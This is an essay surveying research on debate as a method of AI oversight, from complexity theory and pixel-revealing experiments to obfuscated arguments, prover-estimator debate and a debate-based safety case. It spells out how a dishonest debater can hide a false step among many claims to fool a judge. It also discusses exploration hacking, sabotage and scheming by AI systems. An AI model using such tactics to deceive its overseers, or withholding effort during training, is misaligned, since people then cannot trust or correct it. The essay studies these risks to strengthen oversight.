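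The best reply to the worry about scattered evidence comes from the original debate proposal, *AI safety via debate* by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018). They describe the full case for an answer as a tree, in which each argument branches into objections and the replies to them. The tree may be far too large for anybody to read, but a debate follows only one path through it, because at each point the debaters pick the branch they most disagree about. Irving et al. suggest that long arguments are usually long because they cover many branches, and that the rest become unnecessary when an opponent has to choose one.

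Their example of counting prime numbers shows how the procedure works. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. A judge can't check the total without an enormous amount of work. But Alice also has to say how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half, and the two counts must add up to her total. Since her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too. Bob points out a wrong one, and Alice splits that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds, they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check the additions and test that number.

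Irving and colleagues connect this procedure to computational complexity, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Represent the judge by a program H that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, the judge can answer only questions that are easy to solve. With one AI system to propose a solution, the judge can also answer questions whose solutions are easy to check. With two systems debating, the answer to a question q is yes if

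there is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes

Here x₀ is Alice's opening statement, x₁ is Bob's reply, and so on. The answer is yes if Alice can open in a way that leaves her a winning response to anything Bob says. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can lead this judge to the right answer on any question in PSPACE. That class contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if doing so takes exponential time. It includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

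Later work shows how little the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits that a judge must inspect. Alice writes out the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the value Alice gave for that step, and its two inputs. For a computation with m elementary steps, that comes to about

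log₂(m) + 3

bits, or 23 for a million steps. Compared with this, 3.5% of a story is a lot of text.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with PSPACE an analogy, and don't expect practical machine learning to reach the whole class. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models scale this way and how the count changes when debaters have limited computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning, despite the "tempting" conclusion that a human judge could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems. This focus on learning seems right, because a proof that honesty wins under perfect play doesn't show that training will produce debaters who play that way.

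### The pixel experiments

Irving and colleagues tested part of the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two debaters saw an image that was hidden from the judge. One named the correct digit and the other named a wrong one. They then took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, for a total of six out of 784 in one version and four in another. The judge was a neural network that had learned to classify digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. The debaters chose pixels with a search algorithm that could consult the judge and tried 10,000 continuations before each move.

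| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar free to change digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The standard behind the debate percentages was strict, because an image counted as a win for honesty only if the honest debater beat all nine possible lies. Making the liar commit to one digit at the start accounted for more than two-thirds of the improvement with four pixels and about half of it with six. A liar who could wait to see which wrong digit the pixels suggested did much better. A summary claim in a longer argument similarly fixes what the debater has to defend.

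However, the cause of the gain is unclear because the baseline used random pixels. The comparison therefore combines the benefit of an expert choosing the evidence with the benefit of having an opponent. A consultancy version, in which one expert chooses all the pixels to support a randomly assigned digit, would have helped to separate the two.

The lies that worked mostly claimed strokes that weren't there. The judge often accepted that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Debaters could reveal only pixels that contained some ink, so the honest debater couldn't refute the 8 by showing a blank pixel where it would have a stroke. Irving and colleagues suspect that this restriction explains the pattern. A debater who can only quote has the same difficulty showing that something is absent from a text, or that a program has no flaw.

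The debaters in the digit game can't talk, so neither can challenge the other to defend part of a claim. They can in a second game, where two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue in ordinary language before a judge who can't see it. Each may reveal only one pixel. Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who is lying, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the rectangle, and they go on until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel. If Alice is lying about that pixel, Bob can reveal it and win, so if he doesn't, he is admitting that she told the truth. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie successfully, but they left formal experiments to later work.

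### What the opponent has to know

The prime-counting debate works only if Bob knows which half of the range contains Alice's error, so he has to be able to count primes about as well as she can. If he guesses, he may pick the half she counted correctly, and she wins with a false total. Irving and colleagues therefore say that debate relies on debaters of roughly equal strength. Equal strength is not enough if neither debater can find the false step, as can happen with an obfuscated argument.

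The ten-feature claim shows how good the opponent must be. Suppose the judge has seen three features hold, still gives even odds on each of the other seven, and knows that the opponent fails to expose a false claim with probability m. If the opponent names no false feature, the judge's probability for the claim should rise from 1/128 to

1 / (1 + 127m)

If an opponent who catches 90% of false claims stays silent, the judge's confidence in the claim rises to only 7%. With an opponent who catches 99%, it rises to 44%, and with one who catches 99.9%, to 89%. If the judge had started at even odds on the claim as a whole, silence from the 90% opponent would have raised that confidence to 91%. So an opponent's silence is good evidence for a claim that was already plausible, but weak evidence for one that depends on many independent parts all being right.

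An opponent can sometimes expose a false claim without knowing where the error is. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system, Alice, that defends a statistical assumption by appeal to published papers. The judge will accept the assumption if most of the papers in the field are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds do. If the assumption fails this test, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of the ones she relies on. Her opponent, Bob, can pick one of the papers she relies on at random and have at least a 25% chance of exposing her. After ten independent picks, the chance is at least 94%.

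The method fails if Alice claims a bare majority, 50 papers out of 99. A single bad paper would then overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues change the rules so that Bob wins if he can show that Alice's conclusion depends too heavily on small errors. They argue that when every step relies on fuzzy human judgement, people should distrust an argument that any single mistake could overturn. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on a given argument if the debate can use the human judge only by asking for verdicts.

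This is encouraging for a trend across many studies. A few mistakes don't overturn a clear majority, so Bob can learn a lot about the whole from a handful of random checks. He needs more checks when each paper's correctness is a complex question. If he has a one-in-four chance of picking a flawed branch at each of three levels, he reaches a false claim in one run out of 64, and needs nearly 300 runs to be 99% sure of catching Alice. Checking every branch, with 99 at each level, would take almost a million judgements.

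The method doesn't help with a claim that a program has no flaws. One bad line in a million makes the claim false, and a random check finds that line only one time in a million. Under the rule against sensitive arguments, Alice would lose even if the program were perfect, unless she found a more robust argument. For claims like this, the judge still needs an opponent who can find the flaw.

Forecasts raise a different difficulty, because there may be no false step to find. Irving and colleagues show that debaters can settle a dispute about a long simulation by repeatedly halving the part in dispute, provided that each state fully determines the next. If chance plays a part, a dishonest debater can choose a lucky outcome at every step. Each flip in a run of twenty heads is ordinary, but such a run happens about once in a million attempts. An opponent who can challenge only one flip at a time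 has nothing to object to. The opponent can sometimes point to a total that looks wrong, such as the number of heads, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a total always exists, and they leave the problem open.

They are also unsure about arguments that combine several kinds of evidence. One debater can summarise the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the parts combine by a simple rule, such as addition, but it is less clear whether it works when the disagreement is about how much weight each part should get.

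### How much of this hidden-passage debates test

Most hidden-passage debates test little of the recursive argument. When a quotation can settle a dispute in one or two exchanges, the debaters have no reason to split a claim into smaller and smaller parts. Michael and colleagues ran free-form debates that averaged fewer than three rounds, and the judge based the decision on the whole transcript.

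The judging rules also differed. In the original proposal, a debater who shows that any one of the opponent's claims is false wins, however good the others are. Without that rule, a debater can't safely ignore the rest of the tree. Michael and colleagues dropped it because human debaters misread stories and make honest mistakes. They accept that the method loses some of its power when a judge waits for positive proof and doesn't count a failure to refute as evidence. Their debaters also didn't always respond directly to each other, which contributed to 21% of the debate errors.

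A simple version of the challenge did take place, in which debaters disputed particular claims and judges asked them for particular passages. But these challenges led almost immediately to a sentence in the story. They show that an opponent can help when the disputed point is one step from the evidence, but they don't show much about whether an opponent can help when it is ten steps away.

QuALITY's labels would allow a more direct test. Researchers could run debates on questions that readers said needed only a sentence or two of the passage, and on questions that needed most or all of it, with the same limit on quotes. If accuracy fell sharply on the second group, short evidence would explain much of the success on the first. If accuracy held up, the debaters would have found some way to use scattered evidence despite the limit. The debates on physics puzzles that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano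 ran at OpenAI did have an explicit recursive structure, and they had no text to quote. In those debates, the debaters encountered long arguments that both knew were wrong, but neither could identify a faulty step.

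## Experts who have read everything relevant

Everyone who has read *The Cool War* has all the evidence there is about why Pashkov sold the arms. Both debaters can reread the story, which contains the evidence against any false claim about it, so an honest debater can in principle answer every false claim an opponent makes. If a debater who has the whole story can't produce a passage that contradicts a claim, the judge can infer that there probably isn't one.

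In the New York debates, the most common cause of wrong verdicts was an honest debater's failure to use important evidence from a story that the debater had in full. A more careful reading could have prevented those failures. Outside the task, however, an expert can read every existing document on a question and still be unable to refute a false claim about it.

### Known gaps, unlocated errors and blind spots

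Experts sometimes know what evidence they lack. Suppose patients will take a drug for ten years, but the only trial lasted two. Both debaters know that nobody has the long-term data, and they can tell the judge. They may disagree about what the data would show, but the judge can at least see how much is unknown and wait for a longer trial.

In other cases, experts know that something is wrong but can't find the mistake. An engineer might run a simulation of an aircraft wing and get a result that violates the conservation of energy. The model must contain a mistake, but it could be in any of thousands of interacting parts. A debater who has to name the faulty part can't do it, even though both debaters know that the result is wrong.

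The hardest case is an unknown unknown, a relevant fact or error that the expert does not know it has missed. If both debaters miss the same thing, nobody raises it. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. In a more ordinary case, a programmer may rely on a library's documentation without knowing that the company's servers run a different version. A person can check the version in a minute if an opponent raises the possibility, but if neither debater does, the judge cannot tell from the debate that anything is wrong.

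### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater can create an unlocated error on purpose. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* (2020), after testing debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges. In an "obfuscated argument", as they call it, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which few of the very many steps are false. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

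The post includes a recipe in formal logic, where an "if" claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Suppose that a debater has to defend a false claim, F. The debater picks a statement, A, that neither side can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false, and then makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together, these imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be false, but nobody can say which without settling A. The debater then defends both claims in the same way, using new unsettled statements. To defend A, for example, the debater picks a statement B and claims that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. Exactly one of these new claims is false if A is false, and both are true if A is true. Each round doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one of them false. After ten rounds there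 are 1,024 claims, and even the debater doesn't know which one is false.

An opponent who has to challenge a random step in a 1,000-step argument with one false step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. If the challenged step passes a perfect check, a judge who started at even odds should be only 50.03% confident that the argument is sound. The opponent would need about 3,000 random challenges, spread over separate debates, to have a 95% chance of catching the false step. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone able to check that many steps could have the debaters write out their arguments in full and check everything.

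A looser version of the logical recipe works for physics arguments. The dishonest debater picks a relevant subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that is probably true if the dishonest debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments this way for every physics question they were studying, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string.

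A judge who, as a defence, distrusts any long argument that a single mistake could ruin would also distrust some honest arguments. In one, the honest side's case had already reached about 30 subquestions with less than half of the argument expanded, and the largest disagreement over a final subquestion was between near certainty and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable.

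The team hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so some of these arguments may be easier to refute than they seemed. The tactic's value was less clear in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater already has simpler tricks, such as using ambiguous words or distracting from a weak point.

An honest debater can sometimes avoid losing by convincing the judge that any flaw would have been easy to find. RSA-2048, for example, is a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is a product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. A dishonest debater who says that RSA-2048 can't be factored can pick some number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. The honest debater can offer a proof that the quick test works, but the opponent can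 reply that this proof also has a hidden mistake.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater might convince the judge that the proof is much easier to check than the search for factors, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence. But in physics, an expert may trust one approach over another because of a feel for the subject that they got from solving many problems and can't put into words.

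Obfuscated arguments also weaken the theoretical case for debate. The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. For debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only answers in the class MA, which have a proof short enough for a debater to write out in full and for a randomised procedure to check. That excludes many useful arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an argument can be short in a form that an AI system can check, but far too long for the system to produce in steps simple enough for a person to check.

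### Why short stories rarely cause this problem

Barnes and Christiano think a judge can still trust an argument if it is small enough for an opponent to search completely, or robust enough to be correct unless it contains many flaws. Debates about short stories are nearly always small enough. In New York, a dishonest debater had about 2,000 characters on average for the whole case, so the opponent could compare every sentence with the story.

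The story also gives a dishonest debater little material for an obfuscated argument. Such an argument needs many relevant statements that neither debater can settle, but debaters can settle most statements about the story's events from the text. Ambiguities, such as a character's motives, may support a few disputed inferences, but not hundreds. A judge's success in these debates therefore shows very little about how the judge would handle an obfuscated argument.

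### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules of debate so that an honest opponent no longer has to find the false step. Three of its authors proposed the method in 2025, and the other three later found and corrected an error in the main theorem.

In the new protocol, a prover, Alice, makes the argument, and an estimator, Bob, says how likely each part is to be true. The debate has six steps:

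1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks her answer down into a few subclaims that would together establish it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including any connections between them, such as "exactly one of these is false".
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim, and continue until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.
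6. The judge decides whether the last claim is true. Alice gains the difference between the verdict and Bob's probability if she predicted its direction correctly, and loses that amount if she didn't.

Alice also gets a reward at the start that depends on how much Bob agrees with her answer. During the debate, she can gain by predicting how Bob's probabilities will contradict each other. For example, he might call a claim unlikely and then give its subclaims probabilities that make it likely. Bob loses the same amount that Alice gains.

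Suppose Alice presents the 1,000-step argument as ten subclaims, each supported by ten more, and each of those by ten single steps. Bob knows the conclusion is false but has no idea where the error is. Under the old rules he had to guess, and he nearly always lost. Now he can say that the conclusion is false and that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, which makes each 90% likely to be true. At the next level he says 99%, and at the last level 99.9%. If Alice always says that his final number is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 debates out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other one, so on average she gains nothing. To do better, she would have to know more than Bob about where the error is.

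The rules also have to protect an honest Alice. Bob could give exactly the same numbers for an argument whose 1,000 steps are all true. Alice would be right to call his last number too low, but she would gain only 0.001 each time, so it would take on the order of a thousand debates to distinguish her from a dishonest prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore rely on an assumption called stability, which requires that small errors about the parts of an argument have little effect on its conclusion. If the chance of being wrong about each subclaim is at most ε, then

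chance of being wrong about the conclusion ≤ ρε

A larger ρ means a more fragile argument. If a claim needs all ten of its subclaims to hold, ρ is 10, because ten separate 1% risks can add up to a 10% risk. If the claim needs only a majority of its subclaims and all ten are true, ρ is 2. For a majority claim that two-thirds of the evidence supports, like the earlier one about published papers, ρ is 4.

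For a debate with d levels, training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal. With three levels and ten subclaims per claim, training takes about 1,000 debates if every subclaim must hold, which is no better than random challenges. It takes about 8 if each claim needs only a majority of its subclaims to hold and all of them are true.

The theorem shows that if Alice is honest, can answer every subquestion, and has a stable way of breaking down the problem, she earns a positive average reward against any Bob, however powerful. If she is dishonest, some Bob using computation comparable to hers can limit her average reward to little more than her correct answers earn, even when her argument is unstable.

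If the assumptions hold on nearly all questions and training finds the best strategies, Alice will answer nearly all questions correctly. If the AI systems can't break their arguments into stable subclaims that they can answer, Alice's average reward falls below a known threshold, so the developer can tell that training has failed.

This is progress, since Bob now needs only sensible estimates of where an error might be. The judge still can't tell a true but fragile argument from an obfuscated one, so the protocol rejects both. Mathematical proofs are fragile because one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving proofs to proof-checking software and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

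The computation Bob needs could also be a serious obstacle. The theorem's bound contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per step. That factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him requires the correct answers, so nobody could use it on a question that people can't already answer. Ordinary training might still find a good enough Bob, but experiments would have to test that.

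The theorem also assumes that the judge rules correctly on the last claim. The limit on Alice's reward holds whether her wrong answers are lies or honest mistakes, but not if the judge makes the same mistakes.

### What a safety case has to assume

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on this kind of training. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is safe. In the sketch, the developer uses a slightly superhuman system to do AI research in a sealed data centre, and wants to be sure that the system won't sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. The developer trains the system through debate to be honest, which the sketch defines as giving correct answers. Under this definition, a system that gives a wrong answer because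 of a blind spot is not honest, even if it sincerely believes the answer.

Nobody can check the system's answers directly, so the safety case compares debate with an imaginary process that would take far too much computation to run. In this process, the debaters set out every possible argument and counterargument, and simulated human judges assess every branch. The developer has to show that real debates give almost the same answers as this process, and that those answers are mostly true.

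Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to the claim that real debates match the full process. The claim that the full process finds the truth depends on what the debaters and judges can know and express, and Buhl and colleagues list several ways it could fail:

- A system may have learned something from many examples and have no step-by-step argument for it. They consider this especially plausible in AI research, where a good sense of which experiments to run is hard to defend by deduction.
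- A false claim may look well supported because a debater uses one word in different senses in different branches. A judge who sees only the end of a branch may not notice.
- Judges may have biases that nobody has identified. Random mistakes should average out over training, but training would reward the same bias again and again.

Even where an argument exists, turning knowledge of this kind into explicit steps might require a tree too large for training to handle.

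The debaters also have to use what they know. A model could fail to try a strong counterargument during training, so that training never reinforces it. This is called exploration hacking. If two copies of a model both did this, the judge would hear no counterargument, just as if they shared a blind spot. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the models aren't passing up strategies that would earn high rewards. Buhl and colleagues have some early ideas for getting this evidence but say that nobody yet knows how. In a comment on the online version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, one critic argues that a universal guarantee would be almost as hard to get as alignment itself, because it would require getting the system to reveal any secret it knew that people could verify, even an arbitrary password.

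The sketch limits the damage from these problems by using a setting where a few wrong answers can't cause a disaster. It also excludes questions that involve value judgements and assumes the system isn't extremely superhuman. Even so, Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques can support a strong argument. Their open questions include whether obfuscated arguments appear in practice and whether instability is a real problem.

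### Truths that oversight cannot reach

The critic also doubts that even an ideal debate would find the truth in the cases that matter, because some answers may depend on rules of thumb that are hard to justify. Elsewhere in the discussion, a member of the team accepts that some truths may stay out of reach and suggests a way to handle such cases. In the team member's example, people know only Newton's physics, and AI systems have discovered a better theory but can't convey it to them through any form of oversight. People would still know the speeds and distances at which they had tested Newton's theory. The debaters might therefore be able to show that a question falls outside that range, and the system could decline to answer it.

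This would let the developer know that there is a truth it can't access, which is much safer than getting a confident wrong answer. But the developer would give up whatever the better theory could have achieved. The team member concedes that this could be fatal if success against competing AI systems requires the better theory.

Another participant objects that philosophy has no equivalent of a tested range of speeds. People can see that a formal theory gives wrong answers to some questions without being able to say where it gives right ones. This objection seems strong for any field where the limits of current knowledge are unclear. The proposal depends on people knowing roughly where their theory stops applying, and they don't know this when dealing with unknown unknowns.

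### When two copies of one model debate

A second copy of the same model is an equally skilled opponent, but it learned from the same data and may have learned the same mistakes. It should be judged by how often it catches flaws that the first copy missed, a rate that may be much lower than its general success rate.

Suppose that each copy misses a share m of flaws, and that the correlation between their misses is φ. A correlation of 0 means that they miss flaws independently, and 1 means that they always miss the same ones. The chance that the second copy misses a flaw that the first has already missed is

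m + φ(1 − m)

The table shows the results when each copy misses 10% of flaws. The last column applies when the judge starts at even odds on a claim that the first copy sincerely believes, and the opponent never objects to a true claim.

| Correlation between misses | Second copy also misses the flaw | Judge's confidence after the opponent stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 65% |
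| 1 | 100% | 50% |

If the two copies' errors are perfectly correlated, the opponent's silence is no evidence that the argument is sound, even though the opponent catches 90% of flaws in general. A judge who assumed the copies were independent would be 91% confident in the argument, when the silence justified no change in confidence.

Repeating the debate doesn't help with errors that the copies share. In the safety case, a version of the system debates each finished research paper several times, and the paper is accepted only if it passes every time. If each debate misses a flaw 10% of the time and the failures are independent, five debates will all miss it about once in 100,000 cases. But if the failures come entirely from a shared blind spot, all five will still miss it 10% of the time.

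Two copies of a model in a debate probably don't make all the same errors, because they have different jobs. A copy told to find fault may notice something that the copy writing the answer overlooked. A model from another developer might share fewer blind spots with the first, but if it is weaker, it will also miss more flaws. To choose between a copy and another developer's model, a developer would have to measure how much each one's errors overlap with the first model's, on questions as hard as the ones it wants to oversee.

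Hidden-passage experiments can't provide that measurement, because the researchers use the answer key to assign one debater the correct answer. Even if both copies of GPT-4-Turbo misread the story and preferred the same wrong answer, one of them still had to argue for the right one. Without an answer key, two copies that share a false belief may have nothing to debate.

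## One correct answer per question

Researchers can give one debater the correct answer only because somebody has already recorded it. For QuALITY, the recorded answer is the majority vote of paid readers, and Michael and colleagues kept only questions on which all the untimed readers agreed. Nobody filters real questions this way, so it matters how much of debate's success depends on the filtering.

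### How readers made the answer key

For *QuALITY*, Richard Pang and colleagues hired 22 question writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. A writer read a whole passage and wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers. Five readers then tried each question under the 45-second limit. Three or five readers with no time limit also chose an answer and said whether the question was answerable and unambiguous.

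The team recorded the majority answer, which differed from the writer's own in about 4% of cases. It dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most readers called ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 of 7,620. About half of the remaining questions form the hard subset.

A "correct" answer is therefore the one that most careful readers chose. These readers earned a bonus on each question where both their answer and their verdict on the question's clarity matched the majority, which gave them a reason to choose what they expected others to choose. When three new readers answered each question in a sample, their majority choice matched the answer key on 97.0% of the easy questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

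Michael and colleagues tried to remove doubtful cases by using only hard questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. But 59% of their questions had only three untimed readers each, and three people often agree by luck. If 70% of all careful readers would choose a particular answer, three readers will all choose it 34% of the time, and five readers will all choose it 17% of the time.

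Some of the remaining questions go beyond plain facts. *QuALITY* reports that 27.8% of a sample of 500 questions from the full dataset called for interpretation or an understanding of symbolism. But the filter removes many questions on which careful readers reach different interpretations, and those questions would show how a judge copes when experts disagree.

Cutting the four answers to two also makes the judge's task easier. If one of the two must be right, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so a judge can choose correctly by elimination without seeing any direct evidence for the right answer.

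### What the question writer had in mind

Some arguable questions got through anyway. After each debate, the debaters rated the official answer on a five-point scale. They called 10% of the answers arguable, 1% probably wrong and 2% definitely wrong. If a judge gets half of the arguable questions right, none of the wrong ones and all of the others, accuracy is about 92%, close to the 92.5% ceiling that Michael and colleagues estimate. They add that the true ceiling may be higher, because debaters can sometimes guess which answer the writer intended even when they think it is wrong.

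This happens in one of the published debates. The story *Rx* has a Red Doctor and a Green Doctor, and the question asks for their specialties. The two answer choices are "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". The first debater immediately quotes a passage showing that the specialties are medicine and surgery, so both answers are wrong. The debater then tries to work out what the question writer was thinking, and suggests that the Red Doctor's blood tests explain "Blood". The judge, "deeply confused", reasons that if the first answer is wrong then the second wins by default, and gives 60% to "Unknown". The session counts as a success because "Unknown" matches the answer key.

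Michael and colleagues asked the judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct, and gave GPT-4 the same description of the judge's job when it debated. In a consultancy about the story *Muck Man*, the judge began by reasoning that one answer seemed too clever for a writer to have invented as a decoy. This inference was reasonable, and the judge could make it without knowing anything about the story.

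Bad questions contributed to 13% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, or about three debates. Unclear questions are a larger problem outside the experiment. A user who asks an AI system an unclear question has no answer key in mind, so its meaning depends on why the user is asking. The debaters have to know the user's purpose already, infer it, or ask. Michael and colleagues warn that a debater could persuade the judge to accept a reading of the question that leads to an answer against the judge's own interests.

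### Four kinds of open question

Some questions can be read in two ways, each with its own answer. One question about *Muck Man* asks for the "primary benefit" of becoming a changeling, a person with an altered body. The consultant argued for superhuman powers because the main character wanted them for his own plans. The judge decided that the question was about changelings in general and correctly chose efficient labour and shorter prison sentences. Both readings are defensible, and a user could have said which one they meant.

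Other questions have a clear meaning but leave out what the answer will be used for. Whether a bridge is strong enough depends on what will cross it. An engineer who learns that it will carry only bicycles can give a definite answer.

An answer may also have to meet several criteria. A good summary is accurate, complete and short, and making it more complete usually makes it longer. Suppose one summary scores 9 for accuracy and 5 for completeness, while another scores 7 and 8. With equal weights, the second wins by 7.5 to 7. If accuracy counts for 70%, the first wins by 7.8 to 7.3. Debaters can help the judge score each summary, but the judge also needs a reason to prefer one set of weights.

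Finally, people who agree on all the facts can want different things. Two residents may accept the same forecasts for a new bypass, but one may oppose it because it would destroy a wood. Michael argues that no single debater could serve everybody on such questions, because the arguments worth raising depend on what the listener values. He therefore rejects the idea that a truthful AI system could simply tell people what they ought to do. People leave things out when they say what they want, which he calls the specification gap. They are also often wrong about what they want. He calls this the idealization gap and says researchers have no idea how to bridge it.

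### From "Stalemate in Space" to a policy report

A question about the story *Stalemate in Space* shows how much the multiple-choice format helps the judge. Evelyn poses as a dancer to get into the compound of Perat, an official who can read minds. The question is what their relationship is like. The wrong answer is that Perat manipulates Evelyn because he has probed her true consciousness. The correct answer is that he trusts her because she has fooled him. She fooled him by feeding him false memories.

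The debaters spent much of the session arguing about who had shot Evelyn's father. Evelyn had, but the debater with the correct answer lied and blamed another woman. The opponent exposed the lie, and the judge ended at 99% for the wrong answer. The lie about the shooting didn't disprove the correct answer, that Perat trusted Evelyn. But because there were only two answers, the judge's loss of confidence in one debater was enough to settle on the other's answer.

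Without a list of answers, the judge would have to assess a paragraph describing the relationship. One might say that Perat trusts Evelyn because her false memories deceive him. Another might say he never fully trusts her, because he keeps his probe in her mind while she dances for him. Both can quote the story accurately, and both are partly right. The judge would have to decide whether "trust" is the right word for a man who keeps checking, and whether a paragraph that omits the shooting leaves out something essential. Refuting one paragraph would no longer prove the other correct, since a third might be better than both.

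A story at least contains a limited number of facts. Suppose a city council asks an AI system for a report on whether to charge drivers for entering the centre. The report predicts less traffic and cleaner air, estimates the revenue, and recommends the charge. Checking its figures is the part of reviewing it that most resembles a hidden-passage task.

The judge also has to decide whether the report should have covered night-shift workers who can't take a bus, and whether two pages on revenue and one paragraph on shops is a sensible balance. The judgment also depends on whether the council mainly wants to reduce traffic or raise money. Even after the judge has settled all of this, council members who care most about the cost to poorer drivers may reject a recommendation that others accept.

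### Debating whether the report contains a serious error

Debaters could argue over a yes/no claim about an open-ended answer. Michael describes debate as training copies of a model to argue for "yes/no positions on any answer". For example, two debaters could argue about whether the council's report contains a serious error. Proposer-critic debate already works much like this.

This keeps much of the structure of a debate about a story. There are two positions, and evidence against one supports the other. The report is a fixed text that both sides can quote, even if they dispute its sources. The critic can pick out the weakest passage, so the judge doesn't have to assess the whole report. If the report claims that a charge cut traffic by 30% in another city but the study it cites found 13%, the judge can settle the point as easily as in a debate about a story.

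Omissions are harder to judge. The critic can say that the report ignores night-shift workers, and the judge can confirm that no sentence mentions them. But every report leaves out far more than it covers, and the judge can't tell from the report's text whether this omission is serious. A skilled critic could make any report look negligent by listing topics it doesn't cover.

A similar problem arises when every sentence in the report is true but the emphasis is badly wrong, because the critic then has no false sentence to quote. Widening the definition of "serious error" to include poor balance would let the critic object, but the judge would again have to decide how much each consideration should count.

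The verdict also doesn't distinguish between two acceptable reports, even if one is far more useful, or between two bad ones. Michael notes that researchers have done little work on how to choose between wrong answers in a way that pushes a model in the right direction. Longer reports are also more likely to fail. If each page independently has a 2% chance of containing a serious error, a five-page report passes 90% of the time and a fifty-page report only 36%. Training on these verdicts would favour short reports that make few definite claims.

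Debaters could instead argue about which of two reports is better, but then the judge has to weigh accuracy against completeness. The yes/no claim works well when a single fault is decisive, as in a proof or an engineering calculation, but much less well for advice.

### Subquestions on which experts disagree

Debaters might avoid these judgements by breaking a broad question into factual ones. But Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that some of the pieces will remain matters of judgement. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the correct answer, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. They worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

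Their example comes from plans to have AI systems do the research that decides whether the next AI system is safe. Researchers can't directly measure whether that system is scheming (pursuing a hidden objective), so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as experiments on other models. Somebody must judge how relevant each experiment is to the new system. Experts may disagree, and a wrong judgement could invalidate every safety assessment that cites the experiment.

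The council's report raises the same kind of subquestion. If it cites London, which charges drivers to enter its centre, the subquestion is how far London's results apply to a smaller city with few buses. The debaters can agree on every figure from London and still disagree about this.

Debate could make such weaknesses in human judgement more harmful. If judges consistently get one subquestion in twenty wrong, their average accuracy is 95%, but a debater who knows which ones they get wrong can try to steer the dispute there.

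Bowkis and colleagues see another problem in combining results. If ten tests all suggest that a model is safe but share a flaw, a reviewer who counts them as independent evidence will be overconfident. The same is true of repeated debates between copies of a model that share a blind spot.

They argue that existing oversight methods don't handle such correlations adequately. Prover-estimator debate makes some progress by letting the estimator state connections between subclaims, but a person still has to judge the last claim correctly.

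Bowkis and colleagues partly answer their own objection. They argue that breaking a question down remains useful as long as people can judge each piece more accurately than the whole, even if experts still disagree about some pieces. This seems right, since a transport planner who can't say whether the city should adopt the charge may still have a good idea of how much the lack of buses matters. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that how often this holds in alignment research is an open question.

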